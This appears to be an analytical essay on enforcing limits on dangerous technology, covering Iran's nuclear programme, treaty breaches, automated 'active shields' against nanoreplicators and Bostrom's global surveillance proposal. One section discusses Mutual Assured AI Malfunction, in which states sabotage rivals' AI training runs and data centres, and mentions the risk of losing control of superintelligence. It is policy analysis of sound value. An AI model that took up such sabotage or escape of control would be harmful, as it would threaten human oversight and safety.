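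The agreement also stopped permanent members of the Council from using the veto to block the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Governments could complete this "snapback" well within a year and without Russian or Chinese consent.

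#### The US exit and Iran's violations

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal left out Iran's missiles. Iran saw itself as punished without having committed a violation. In 2019 it began to exceed the limits, and it eventually enriched uranium to 60%, as The Washington Times (2026) recounts. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by 60%. In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

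#### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran non-compliant for the first time in almost twenty years. Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel must have prepared the attack long before the vote, so the finding was not its cause. The United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

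#### The return of sanctions

Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China called this illegitimate and said they would not recognise the sanctions. *Snapback*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the dispute as part of a wider crisis of legitimacy in international institutions. The procedure had bypassed the veto, but it could not make Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, enforce the sanctions. The World Bank still expected Iran's economy to shrink by 2.3% in 2026. A parliamentary briefing, summarised in Global Sanctions' *UK Parliament Library publishes Iran 2026 outlook briefing* (2026), links that forecast to sanctions, including the renewed UN ones.

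#### War in 2026

By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to an IAEA (2025) statement. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Geneva on 26 February 2026. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* reports that Trump presented the strikes partly as a chance to change the regime.

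The timing condition probably did not call for an attack then. The Arms Control Association's *Trump's Chaotic and Reckless Iran Nuclear Policy*, published before the war, estimated that Iran would need years to rebuild its enrichment plants and months to turn even small amounts of uranium into metal for a weapon. The association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* blamed Trump's impatience partly on negotiators who misunderstood the Iranian programme. The association favours diplomacy, and its estimates depend on Iran having no working secret plant, which nobody could confirm because Iran was refusing access to the bombed sites. An attack would not have removed that uncertainty.

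The two sides agreed on a ceasefire on 8 April and later extended it, according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026). In June they agreed on a memorandum that opened 60 days of negotiations. Under it, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Within days they disagreed about inspections. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could come only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Six months after the February attack, fighting had resumed and there were no talks on ending it, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026*.

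#### What inspectors can see now

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr in the quarter before November 2026. They had still not seen the new plant at Isfahan. The IAEA told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

The agency has also lost track of more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. That stock contains at least 240 kg of uranium-235, nearly ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. Some of it may lie under rubble. If Iran has moved part of it, inspectors may never be able to account for all of it.

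Iran's parliament has discussed leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Iran has reasons to stay. An analyst quoted by DW, the German broadcaster, says remaining a member while limiting inspections lets Iran keep others uncertain about its capabilities. Giving notice of withdrawal would also start a three-month waiting period during which Iran could expect another attack.

Bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, which no sanction had achieved. It also ended most inspection, and VCDNP warns that the war may have made Iran's leaders more determined to get a weapon. Earlier preventive strikes had different outcomes. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq greatly expanded the secret programme that inspectors later missed. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor it lost to a strike in 2007. Other governments may notice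 that nobody has bombed North Korea since it acquired nuclear weapons. If they conclude that a bomb protects its owner from attack, they will value g more highly.

### Overlooking breaches to save a treaty

Some critics think enforcement problems start well before a case reaches the Security Council, with governments that do not want to find a breach. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that democratic leaders who have promoted a treaty are slow to admit that it has failed. Admitting this would suggest that they had left their country less safe and might force them to spend more on weapons.

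In her best example, from the 1930s, Germany announced that its battleship *Bismarck* displaced 35,000 tons, the treaty limit, when the true figure was 41,700. A senior British naval planner who had helped negotiate the naval agreement with Germany wrote that Britain's main safeguard was the "good faith of the signatories". The British accepted the real size only after they sank the ship and questioned its survivors.

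Dodge finds similar delays in later cases:

| Breach | When the United States made a formal finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences | 1985, two years after its discovery | The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 |
| Russian missile banned by the INF Treaty | 2014, after at least a year of private talks | The United States left the treaty in 2019 |
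| Russia's refusal of inspections under New START | Early 2023 | Russia suspended its participation weeks later |

Before the Senate approved New START, the State Department said that the United States could respond to Russian cheating by quickly putting more warheads on its missiles and bombers. The United States did not do so when Russia shut the inspectors out. Dodge wants Congress to demand specific consequences for violations before it approves a treaty, and she wants a "red team" to challenge the negotiators' assumptions. She also thinks presidents should celebrate agreements less, so that they can admit violations earlier.

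The delays in these cases were real, but Dodge doubts that arms control helps the United States at all and does not weigh what the treaties prevented in the meantime. Governments can also have good reasons to wait, because publishing evidence may expose a spy and allies need time to examine it. By the end of 2018 the United States had persuaded all of NATO that Russia was violating the INF Treaty, which made it harder for Russia to blame Washington for the treaty's collapse. Dodge attributes the Soviet admission about Krasnoyarsk to political change in Moscow. That change mattered, but the United States had also said it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar.

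Tolerating a breach can be sensible in each case and still be harmful over time. If a small violation does 2 units of harm to the injured country and the collapse of the treaty would do 10, the country is better off complaining and staying in the treaty. A rival that understands this can commit one small violation after another. By the sixth, the total harm is 12, more than the collapse would have done, though no single violation justified ending the treaty. Governments can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on penalties that leave the treaty in place, such as extra inspections or the suspension of one benefit.

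### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

For advanced AI, no treaty limits what states may build, and no board could declare a breach. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that needs neither. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

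Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state racing for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, threatens its rivals. It could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore have a strong motive to sabotage the project before it is finished. They could secretly interfere with training, attack the data centre's computers or, at the extreme, bomb the building. Knowing this, no state would make an open bid for dominance. The researchers think sabotage is easy enough that this already describes the situation.

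Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to act before the feared event, which is closer to Israel's bombing of reactors. MAIM also requires much better information, because a bid for dominance may look like ordinary commercial research, while a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Governments would have to decide, for example, how much automation of AI research was too much, and recognise it in a rival's laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to communicate clear steps of escalation and allow some transparency into data centres. This would help, but states would again have to give rivals access, which deterrence was supposed to avoid.

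A rival might also have little time to act. A run of 10^26 operations that takes 96 days on 30,000 chips would take less than ten days on 300,000. The rival would have to discover the project, judge its purpose and prepare an attack within that period. It could gain time by watching the construction of large data centres, which takes months or years, and planting malicious software long before it was needed. But it would then be preparing to attack facilities that mostly do legitimate work, and their owner might discover the preparations and mistake them for an attack already under way.

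Sabotage may also only delay a project. Around 2009, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months. An AI developer could similarly keep backup copies of a partly trained model and continue training elsewhere. Repeated delays might still make a race pointless or give governments time to negotiate. But the sabotage would have to be very reliable, because such a large prize makes deterrence harder, as in the last row of the earlier table.

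A threat to bomb a data centre may be hard to believe when its owner has nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States could strike Iran without risking nuclear retaliation, but Washington and Beijing could not assume the same of each other. Deniable cyberattacks carry less risk, so the escalation would start with them. A government that expected a rival to dominate it permanently might also accept risks it would otherwise refuse. That makes the threat more credible and war more likely, especially if the government is wrong about how close its rival is to dominance.

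Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. A country with a lead would have more reason to bury its data centres or spread them out, as Iran did when it built its Fordow plant inside a mountain. There is some precedent for accepting vulnerability. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which left each open to the other's nuclear weapons. But their arsenals were roughly equal then, and neither expected to win the race.

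## Active shields: automated defence in place of inspection

Treaties, sanctions and sabotage all depend on governments noticing a breach in time and being willing to act. An automated defence could stop a dangerous device without anyone having to inspect the laboratory that made it or persuade the Security Council to punish its owner. Drexler proposed such a defence in 1986 because he had concluded that nobody could verify a worldwide ban.

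### Drexler's sequence

Drexler began with a problem of timing. Dangerous replicators would be much simpler to design than machines that could stop them, "just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system". Engineers would also need assemblers to build the defence, and anyone with unrestricted assemblers could build replicators. The world would therefore go through a dangerous period before the defence was ready. Drexler wanted a group of cooperating democracies to develop assemblers first and use their lead to get through this period, in roughly this order:

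1. Researchers keep the first replicators behind several walls or in space, and design them to stop after a fixed number of copies.
2. The public gets only "limited assemblers", which make approved products such as houses or computers and cannot make anything else.
3. Scientists who need more freedom use sealed laboratories.
4. The leading group destroys or hides its records of how it made the first assemblers, so that others find it harder to follow.
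5. Engineers and hobbyists compete inside the sealed laboratories, some designing threats and others designing defences. The best defences go on to tests in Earth-like environments in space.
6. The leading group deploys machines that find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy germs.

A sealed laboratory would be about the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair but large enough for millions of assemblers. Layers of sensors and a thick diamond shell would surround it, and any attempt to break in would set off a charge that burned the contents. Users would control the assemblers by computer, and only information could leave.

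However, information alone could cause harm. Someone could perfect a dangerous replicator inside a sealed laboratory and send the design to a person with an unrestricted assembler, so the laboratories would be safe only while such assemblers were scarce. Drexler saw the first five steps as ways to gain time, and expected someone to develop the technology independently eventually.

### A defence that threatens nobody

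Drexler also used "active shield" more broadly, for any automated or partly automated system that protects without threatening. Most defences don't qualify, because they are also useful in an attack. For instance, a weapon that can shoot down missiles can usually destroy a rival's defences in space.

Drexler's example of a shield that would qualify was a set of weapons in orbit that fired only at a mass launch of perhaps a thousand missiles. It could not blockade space, because it would ignore single rockets. Its builders could make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, and no general would give it daily orders. Drexler compared it to a mountain range, which obstructs both armies.

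Foreign inspectors would examine the key designs, components and production steps to confirm what the system could not do, but the builders would not have to give away all the technology. The two sides could also build the system together. Under either arrangement, the country that wanted to reassure its rivals would open its own factories, whereas the usual problem is getting access to a rival's.

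A similar offer failed in the year Drexler's book appeared. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share his planned missile defence with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share equipment for dairies. The summit ended without an agreement because Reagan refused to confine the research to laboratories. Drexler's version required less trust, since Soviet experts could have examined the system themselves. But the Soviet Union would still have had to trust that nobody would change the software afterwards.

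A shield that treats both sides' missiles alike can also help one side more than the other. In 1986 NATO relied partly on nuclear missiles to deter a larger Soviet army. A shield that stopped every mass launch would have removed that deterrent while leaving the Soviet Union with more tanks.

### Three reasons to expect success

Drexler gave three main reasons for thinking a shield against replicators could work. One was that living things have used molecular machines to resist molecular invaders for about a billion years. This shows that defence is possible, but immune systems have preserved species while failing to save vast numbers of individuals. They can also fail against something new. A fungus that people helped spread around the world has probably driven about 90 amphibian species to extinction. Replicators would also be new, and their designers could study the shield before releasing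 them.

Another reason was that defenders fight on home ground, with prepared positions, local knowledge and stockpiled resources. But attackers choose the time and place, and may need to succeed only once. If a shield had a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts got through would be about 63%.

Drexler's third reason was that the shield's builders would have a large lead. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than people, a year's use would give the builders the equivalent of a million years of progress. He admitted that he could not predict the outcome of an open-ended arms race between equals, but he expected the leading group to avoid one by using a temporary but overwhelming military advantage to stop its opponents from catching up. The shield would then face only weapons built in secret.

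The argument is weakest on how the democracies would keep a rival from catching up. Drexler rejected using force to suppress research, because one power would have to conquer rivals armed with nuclear weapons. He also wanted the democracies to avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory. It is hard to see how they could hold a rival back without using such force or making such a threat. Destroying assemblers inside the rival's borders would amount to the suppression he had rejected, even if a machine did it automatically.

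The lead may never exist. Mark Gubrud thinks several powers would probably develop molecular manufacturing at about the same time. He argues in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that each extra year of advantage would be very expensive, so countries that could not afford a crash programme might still finish soon after the leader.

Gubrud also explains why rivals would not wait to find out. If weapons factories could copy themselves every 15 minutes, a country that started six hours late would be 24 doublings behind. Its disadvantage would be about 17 million to one until the leader began to run out of materials. Each country would therefore have a strong reason to start first, even if it wanted only to defend itself.

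### How much warning there would be

A shield has to detect replicators before there are too many to stop. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated how much time a shield would have. ("Ecophagy" means the eating of the environment.) His figures are for hypothetical machines.

Freitas assumed that the smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. The time a population needs to grow is:

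t = T × ln(M ÷ m)

where T is the copying time, m is the mass of the first replicator and M is the final mass. A single replicator would weigh 1.7 × 10^-18 kg, and all the carbon in living things would be enough for about 1.2 × 10^15 kg of them. The formula gives about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

The replicators would also have to spread across the Earth, which would take about a month if the wind carried them from one place. An attacker could reduce that to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites.

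Waste heat is harder to avoid. Freitas expected building each kilogram of replicators to release about 100 megajoules, so rapid growth would heat the surroundings enough to be detected. He took about 4°C of global warming as roughly the threshold for immediate detection. Replicators that grew slowly enough to cause only that much warming would need about 20 months to finish.

That estimate depends heavily on how efficient the replicators are. Freitas's calculations give these minimum times for the last doubling, in which the replicators consume the remaining half of all living matter:

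| Waste heat per kilogram built | Last doubling, if the Earth warms by about 4°C | Last doubling, if the surface reaches the boiling point of water |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 20 months | 12 days |
| 10 megajoules | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 1 megajoule | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 megajoules | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it and thought such efficiency unlikely in a machine complicated enough to digest every kind of living thing. If Freitas was wrong, there would be hours of warning instead of months.

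#### Replicators in the air

In Freitas's most worrying case, airborne replicators take carbon from the air and energy from sunlight. They would copy themselves about every 46 minutes and could block out the Sun in two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect them once they blocked 1% of it, leaving only 3.5 hours before the sky went dark.

Better sensors would add only hours of warning. Freitas thought that air monitors might eventually detect the dust at a hundred-millionth of its final density. This would be a million times more sensitive than waiting for a 1% loss of sunlight, but by the same formula it would extend the warning only to about 14 hours. When a threat grows exponentially, having a defence already in place helps more than detecting the threat slightly earlier.

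Freitas therefore proposed storing defensive machines in advance. These machines could not copy themselves, and 88 kg of them would be kept at each of a million sites, about one per town. Once launched, they would spread fine nets and sweep the atmosphere in about a day. The sky would be dark before they finished, but by then the replicators would have run short of sunlight and stopped growing exponentially. The plan also requires launch sites in nearly every country, so it would depend on the consent of foreign governments.

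#### What Freitas recommended

Freitas wanted an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that could forage for themselves outdoors. He exempted computer simulations, which researchers would need to prepare defences. He also recommended a long-term research programme on defences and continuous infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface by satellite to find unexplained hot spots. As the technology advanced, governments might add direct sampling of land, sea and air.

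Sampling soil would require access to other countries' territory, and someone would still have to verify a moratorium. So Freitas's defence depends partly on the kind of agreement Drexler had hoped to do without.

### The case against shields

#### Attacks on harmless targets

Bill Joy wrote in Wired (2000) that some of Drexler's safeguards seemed naive to him on rereading. He feared that a shield could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living world it was meant to protect. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he later responded to Freitas by calling such a defence "outlandishly dangerous" and said he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

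Freitas's figures show why false alarms matter. In his most thorough scheme, about 10^21 tiny machines would examine every cell on Earth except bacteria about once a year, or about 10^19 cells per second. If the machines mistook one healthy cell in a trillion for a threat, they would raise ten million false alarms every second.

The harm from a false alarm would depend on how the shield responded. If each mistake killed one cell, nobody would notice, since a single human body replaces millions of cells per second. But if each alarm triggered the release of machines that multiplied, a mistake could start the disaster that the shield was supposed to prevent. This strongly supports Freitas's preference for defenders that cannot copy themselves, although a fixed stock of them could run out.

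The novelist John Robert Marlow considered Drexler's shields "seemingly suicidal" and instead proposed, in *The Superswarm Option* (2004), filling the air, oceans and ground with defenders that would multiply when attacked. Each would constantly signal that it was safe, and its neighbours would counterattack if the signals faded. The response would be very fast, but faulty transmitters could also trigger it. Marlow accepted the risk that the swarm itself could malfunction on a large scale, and conceded that nothing could then stop it.

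#### Capture

Even a shield that works perfectly is dangerous if the wrong people control it. Machines that can destroy a forbidden device anywhere could also destroy a rival's factories or help a dictator stay in power. Drexler relied on open institutions with strong checks and balances to prevent such abuse. He pointed out that democratic governments could already devastate continents, and that people lived with this because those governments were fairly stable. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nuclear-armed states deter one another, while Drexler expected one group to have an overwhelming lead.

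#### The period before the shield works

A shield offers no protection until it is built. The Foresight Institute called protective systems "by far the greatest challenge" in managing nanotechnology, and said that the main purpose of regulation must be to gain time to develop them.

Other weapons might also arrive before replicators. A mailing-list reply to Freitas, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, predicts that armies would use molecular manufacturing to make better fighter aircraft and then huge numbers of nuclear weapons, well before anyone fought with microscopic machines. Even if Freitas's calculations were correct, a shield against replicators would not help countries survive that earlier stage.

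#### Rivals who see a weapon

A country that no longer fears retaliation can threaten others more freely, so its rivals may regard even a purely defensive system as preparation for war. Gubrud described how a nuclear power might use molecular manufacturing to dig deep shelters for its whole population. He expected the construction to alarm other countries, even though shelters cannot be used to attack anyone. He thought that shelters combined with missile defences and weapons for a disarming strike could make victory in a major war look possible.

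### Ways to make a shield safer

Freitas and Merkle reply to Joy that stopping work on defences would not stop an attacker. They compare a future emergency system to how cities handle fires. A household extinguisher deals with a burning pan, sprinklers protect a hotel, and aircraft arrive only for forest fires. Defenders could similarly use the smallest response that might work. This would limit the damage from most mistakes, but only if the threat grew slowly enough for people to decide when to escalate.

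Drexler later moved some way back towards the agreements he had doubted in 1986. In a 2004 paper quoted by Freitas and Merkle, he and Chris Phoenix wrote that governments can and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. By then he thought factories could provide the benefits of nanotechnology without such machines. He considered other weapons a greater problem, best handled in the context of military competition and arms control.

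#### Shields run by many parties

The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* proposes dividing control to guard against capture. Many parties would each run a shield that watched for dangerous activity and for misconduct by the other shields. If one shield attacked illegitimately, the rest would combine against it. The parties would publish and test the rules beforehand, and the monitoring system would keep its data encrypted unless it detected an agreed warning sign.

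Dividing one shield into several could make a complete takeover less likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of five equal shields has an independent 10% chance of coming under hostile control over ten years, and that any three can overpower the other two. The chance that hostile groups control at least three is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single shield. But the chance that they control at least one rises to about 41%, so there would probably be more fighting between shields. If all five ran the same faulty software, most of the protection would disappear.

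The Foresight Institute admits that it has no simple answer to the problem of deployment. Everyone might be safer if all parties switched on their shields together, but each would fear that another might do so first. The institute also acknowledges a "great fear" that an active shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. The leading military powers would have to give up much of their advantage to create a balanced system, and the proposal includes no way to make them do so.

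#### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a more gradual approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023). "Defensive acceleration", or d/acc, means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without putting anyone in charge of everyone else. His examples include air filters, faster vaccine development and more secure software. These don't require a leading power or a single moment of deployment, and rivals have little reason to fear defences such as air filters.

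The approach is safest where the defensive tool cannot be used to attack. Many tools can be used for both, such as a program that finds weaknesses in software, which can help someone repair them or break in. Defences also have to improve faster than the threats, and Buterin acknowledged in January 2025 that they might not for advanced AI. He suggested legal liability and, as a last resort, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. For this, large AI systems would use chips that needed regular approval from international bodies to keep running. Chip makers and governments would have to cooperate, as they would under the proposals to monitor compute.

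### Systems that already exist

Missile defences, disease surveillance and automated cyber defences all work partly like an active shield. They detect a threat and help to stop it without anyone first having to determine whether a treaty was broken. How much foreign consent they need depends mostly on where they operate.

| System | What a country can do alone | What needs another country's consent | Can it also serve an attack? |
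|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Place sensors and interceptors at home, at sea or in orbit | Radars and interceptors on foreign soil | Yes |
| Pathogen surveillance | Test its own residents, wastewater and arriving travellers | Samples and visits where an outbreak begins | Not directly |
| Automated cyber defence | Watch and repair its own networks | Removing malicious software from foreign computers | Yes, if it finds or exploits weaknesses |

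Missile defence comes closest to Drexler's space example, but it does not meet his condition of threatening nobody. Some interceptors can also destroy satellites, as the US Navy showed in 2008 when it used one against a failed American satellite. Rivals also react to defences that work poorly. The American system against long-range missiles has hit its target in only a little more than half of its tests, yet in 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defence. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a much larger shield that would include interceptors in orbit, and that May Russia and China jointly called the project deeply destabilising.

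Pathogen surveillance threatens other countries much less, but it gives the most warning when it operates where an outbreak starts. The International Health Regulations require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. The organisation can ask about rumours, but it cannot send investigators into a country without permission. Governments also have reasons not to report outbreaks. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa. A country can test travellers when they land without needing access to other countries, but by then the disease has already begun to spread.

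Cyber defence has produced small versions of Joy's autoimmune problem. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that deleted a harmful worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's repair. Its traffic overloaded networks and disrupted the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. In July 2024 a faulty update to security software from the company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. So many organisations relied on the software that one mistake affected hospitals, banks and airlines on the same day, even though the software, unlike Welchia, did not copy itself.

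A government can protect its own networks without foreign permission, but it may also want to remove malicious software from computers abroad. In 2021 German police used seized servers to send an update that deleted the malicious program Emotet from infected computers around the world. Few people objected, because the update did little except remove something harmful. A shield against replicators would have to do the same with physical objects, and with only a few hours' warning, it would have to destroy them on another country's territory before that country's government could agree.

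## Worldwide surveillance and policing

An active shield would attack a dangerous device after somebody had built it. Police could instead stop people from building one, but only if they noticed every attempt in time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined how much policing that would take and which dangers would remain.

Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion without scarce plutonium or uranium, using only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, because scientists elsewhere would have rediscovered it, and they could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Almost nobody would want to blow up a city, but a few hundred people who did, acting separately, could have destroyed hundreds of cities. Bostrom considers it luck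 that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Under the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, which today would be more than 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

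- **Limited policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

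Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds to be confident the hypothesis is false. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions two of its premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development might not continue.

A small number of willing attackers offers less protection as each attack becomes more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, one successful group would be enough to cause a global catastrophe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and might have attempted such an attack.

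### Which remedy answers which danger

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a discovery could lead to devastation.

| Danger | His illustration | Who would cause the harm | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | The bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | A few people who want destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| Attacking first becomes rewarding | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack could wipe out | A few governments | Global governance |
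| Small harms add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Huge numbers of ordinary people and companies | Ordinary law enforcement, with global governance to make every state take part |
| A new technology hides a fatal risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Responsible people who misjudge the risk | More caution and better risk assessment |

Governments might also try to change people's motives. This could help if only a few states or laboratory workers had the dangerous capability, but Bostrom expects it to help little once anyone can use the technology. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%.

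Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose that each power of ten is equally likely, so that devastation is as likely to take between one and ten attackers as between 100 and 1,000. The risk is then proportional to the logarithm of the number of people willing to attack. Reducing that number from 1,000 to 500 lowers the risk by 10%, while reducing it from a million to 500,000 lowers the risk by 5%.

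### A camera on every person

To show what very intensive policing could look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose guards could watch any inmate. It would work as follows:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that cover several directions. People may take it off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.
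2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
3. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest a wearer who ignores repeated warnings.

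Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He adds some protections, such as software that blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them. In one variation, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymous version of the recording, and the authorities receive the original only if at least ten of them think it should be examined further.

Bostrom calculates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output if it cost $140 per person per year. For today's population of about 8.3 billion, it would cost roughly $1.16 trillion a year, which is still just under 1% of a world economy of about $120 trillion and less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

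The price depends on software filtering out almost everything it monitors. If officers spent one minute a week on each wearer, the world would need about 3.5 million full-time officers, who would cost about $70 billion a year at $20,000 each. An hour a week would require more than 200 million officers and cost over $4 trillion a year, several times the whole budget.

Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He argues that if governments waited for a specific danger to appear, they might have only hours or days to act. For example, a laboratory could publish a result, and a blogger could then explain how anyone might use it to kill millions. A reliable surveillance system would take years to build.

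### False alarms and missed plotters

Even very accurate software would mostly flag innocent people if real plotters were rare. Suppose one person in a billion is plotting mass destruction, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a million. Among eight billion people, it would raise about 8,000 false alarms and find at most eight plotters, so about one flagged person in 1,000 would be guilty. If it made that many new mistakes every day, it would raise nearly three million false alarms a year.

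In Bostrom's system, most of these mistakes would lead to a conversation with an officer, which people might tolerate. The danger would be greater if frightened governments acted on the alarm alone. Bostrom mentions that they might imprison anyone who seemed to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks that after the loss of several cities, the public would probably accept locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. The ratio in the example is 1,000 to one, so the software would have to make a tenth as many mistakes to meet even that standard.

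The balance between plotters caught and innocent people flagged changes if there are more plotters. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. In the table, the software is assumed to catch 99% of plotters and wrongly flag one innocent person in a million.

| Share of people plotting | Plotters among eight billion | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Plotters missed, on average |
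|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 8 | 8,000 | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| One in ten million | 800 | 8,000 | 9% | 8 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 8,000 | 50% | 80 |

False alarms are therefore a weaker objection in the world that Bostrom fears most, but missed plotters are a stronger one. Eighty people who could each destroy a city would be a catastrophe. If a single attacker could kill billions, even the first row would be dangerous, because there would be about an 8% chance that at least one of its eight plotters got through. Engineers would also have very few real plots to test the software on, so they could not know beforehand whether it would catch 99% of them or 60%.

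### Who polices the governments?

National police enforce the rules their own government wants enforced. A government planning a surprise attack could put a surveillance tag on every citizen and exempt its weapons laboratories. The Soviet Union watched its people closely and still ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

Bostrom points out that stronger control at home may make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on states that could effectively tax, conscript and persuade their populations. Surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it is equally likely to make governments more dangerous.

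Policing also has to cover every country. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state without the necessary surveillance would put all the others at risk. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He applies the comparison even to an otherwise well-governed state that refuses the surveillance because its constitution protects privacy.

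A weak version of this duty already exists. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. But Hughes observed in 2007 that most countries did not faithfully align their domestic rules with international agreements on dangerous technology.

A global authority that could overrule governments would need to enter any site without consent, make decisions that no great power could veto, and command enough force to make a nuclear-armed state obey. In Bostrom's example, the authority would order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and would inspect those states as intrusively as necessary. It might keep some nuclear weapons itself, in case a state secretly built new ones. The Baruch Plan would have created an authority with some of these powers, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

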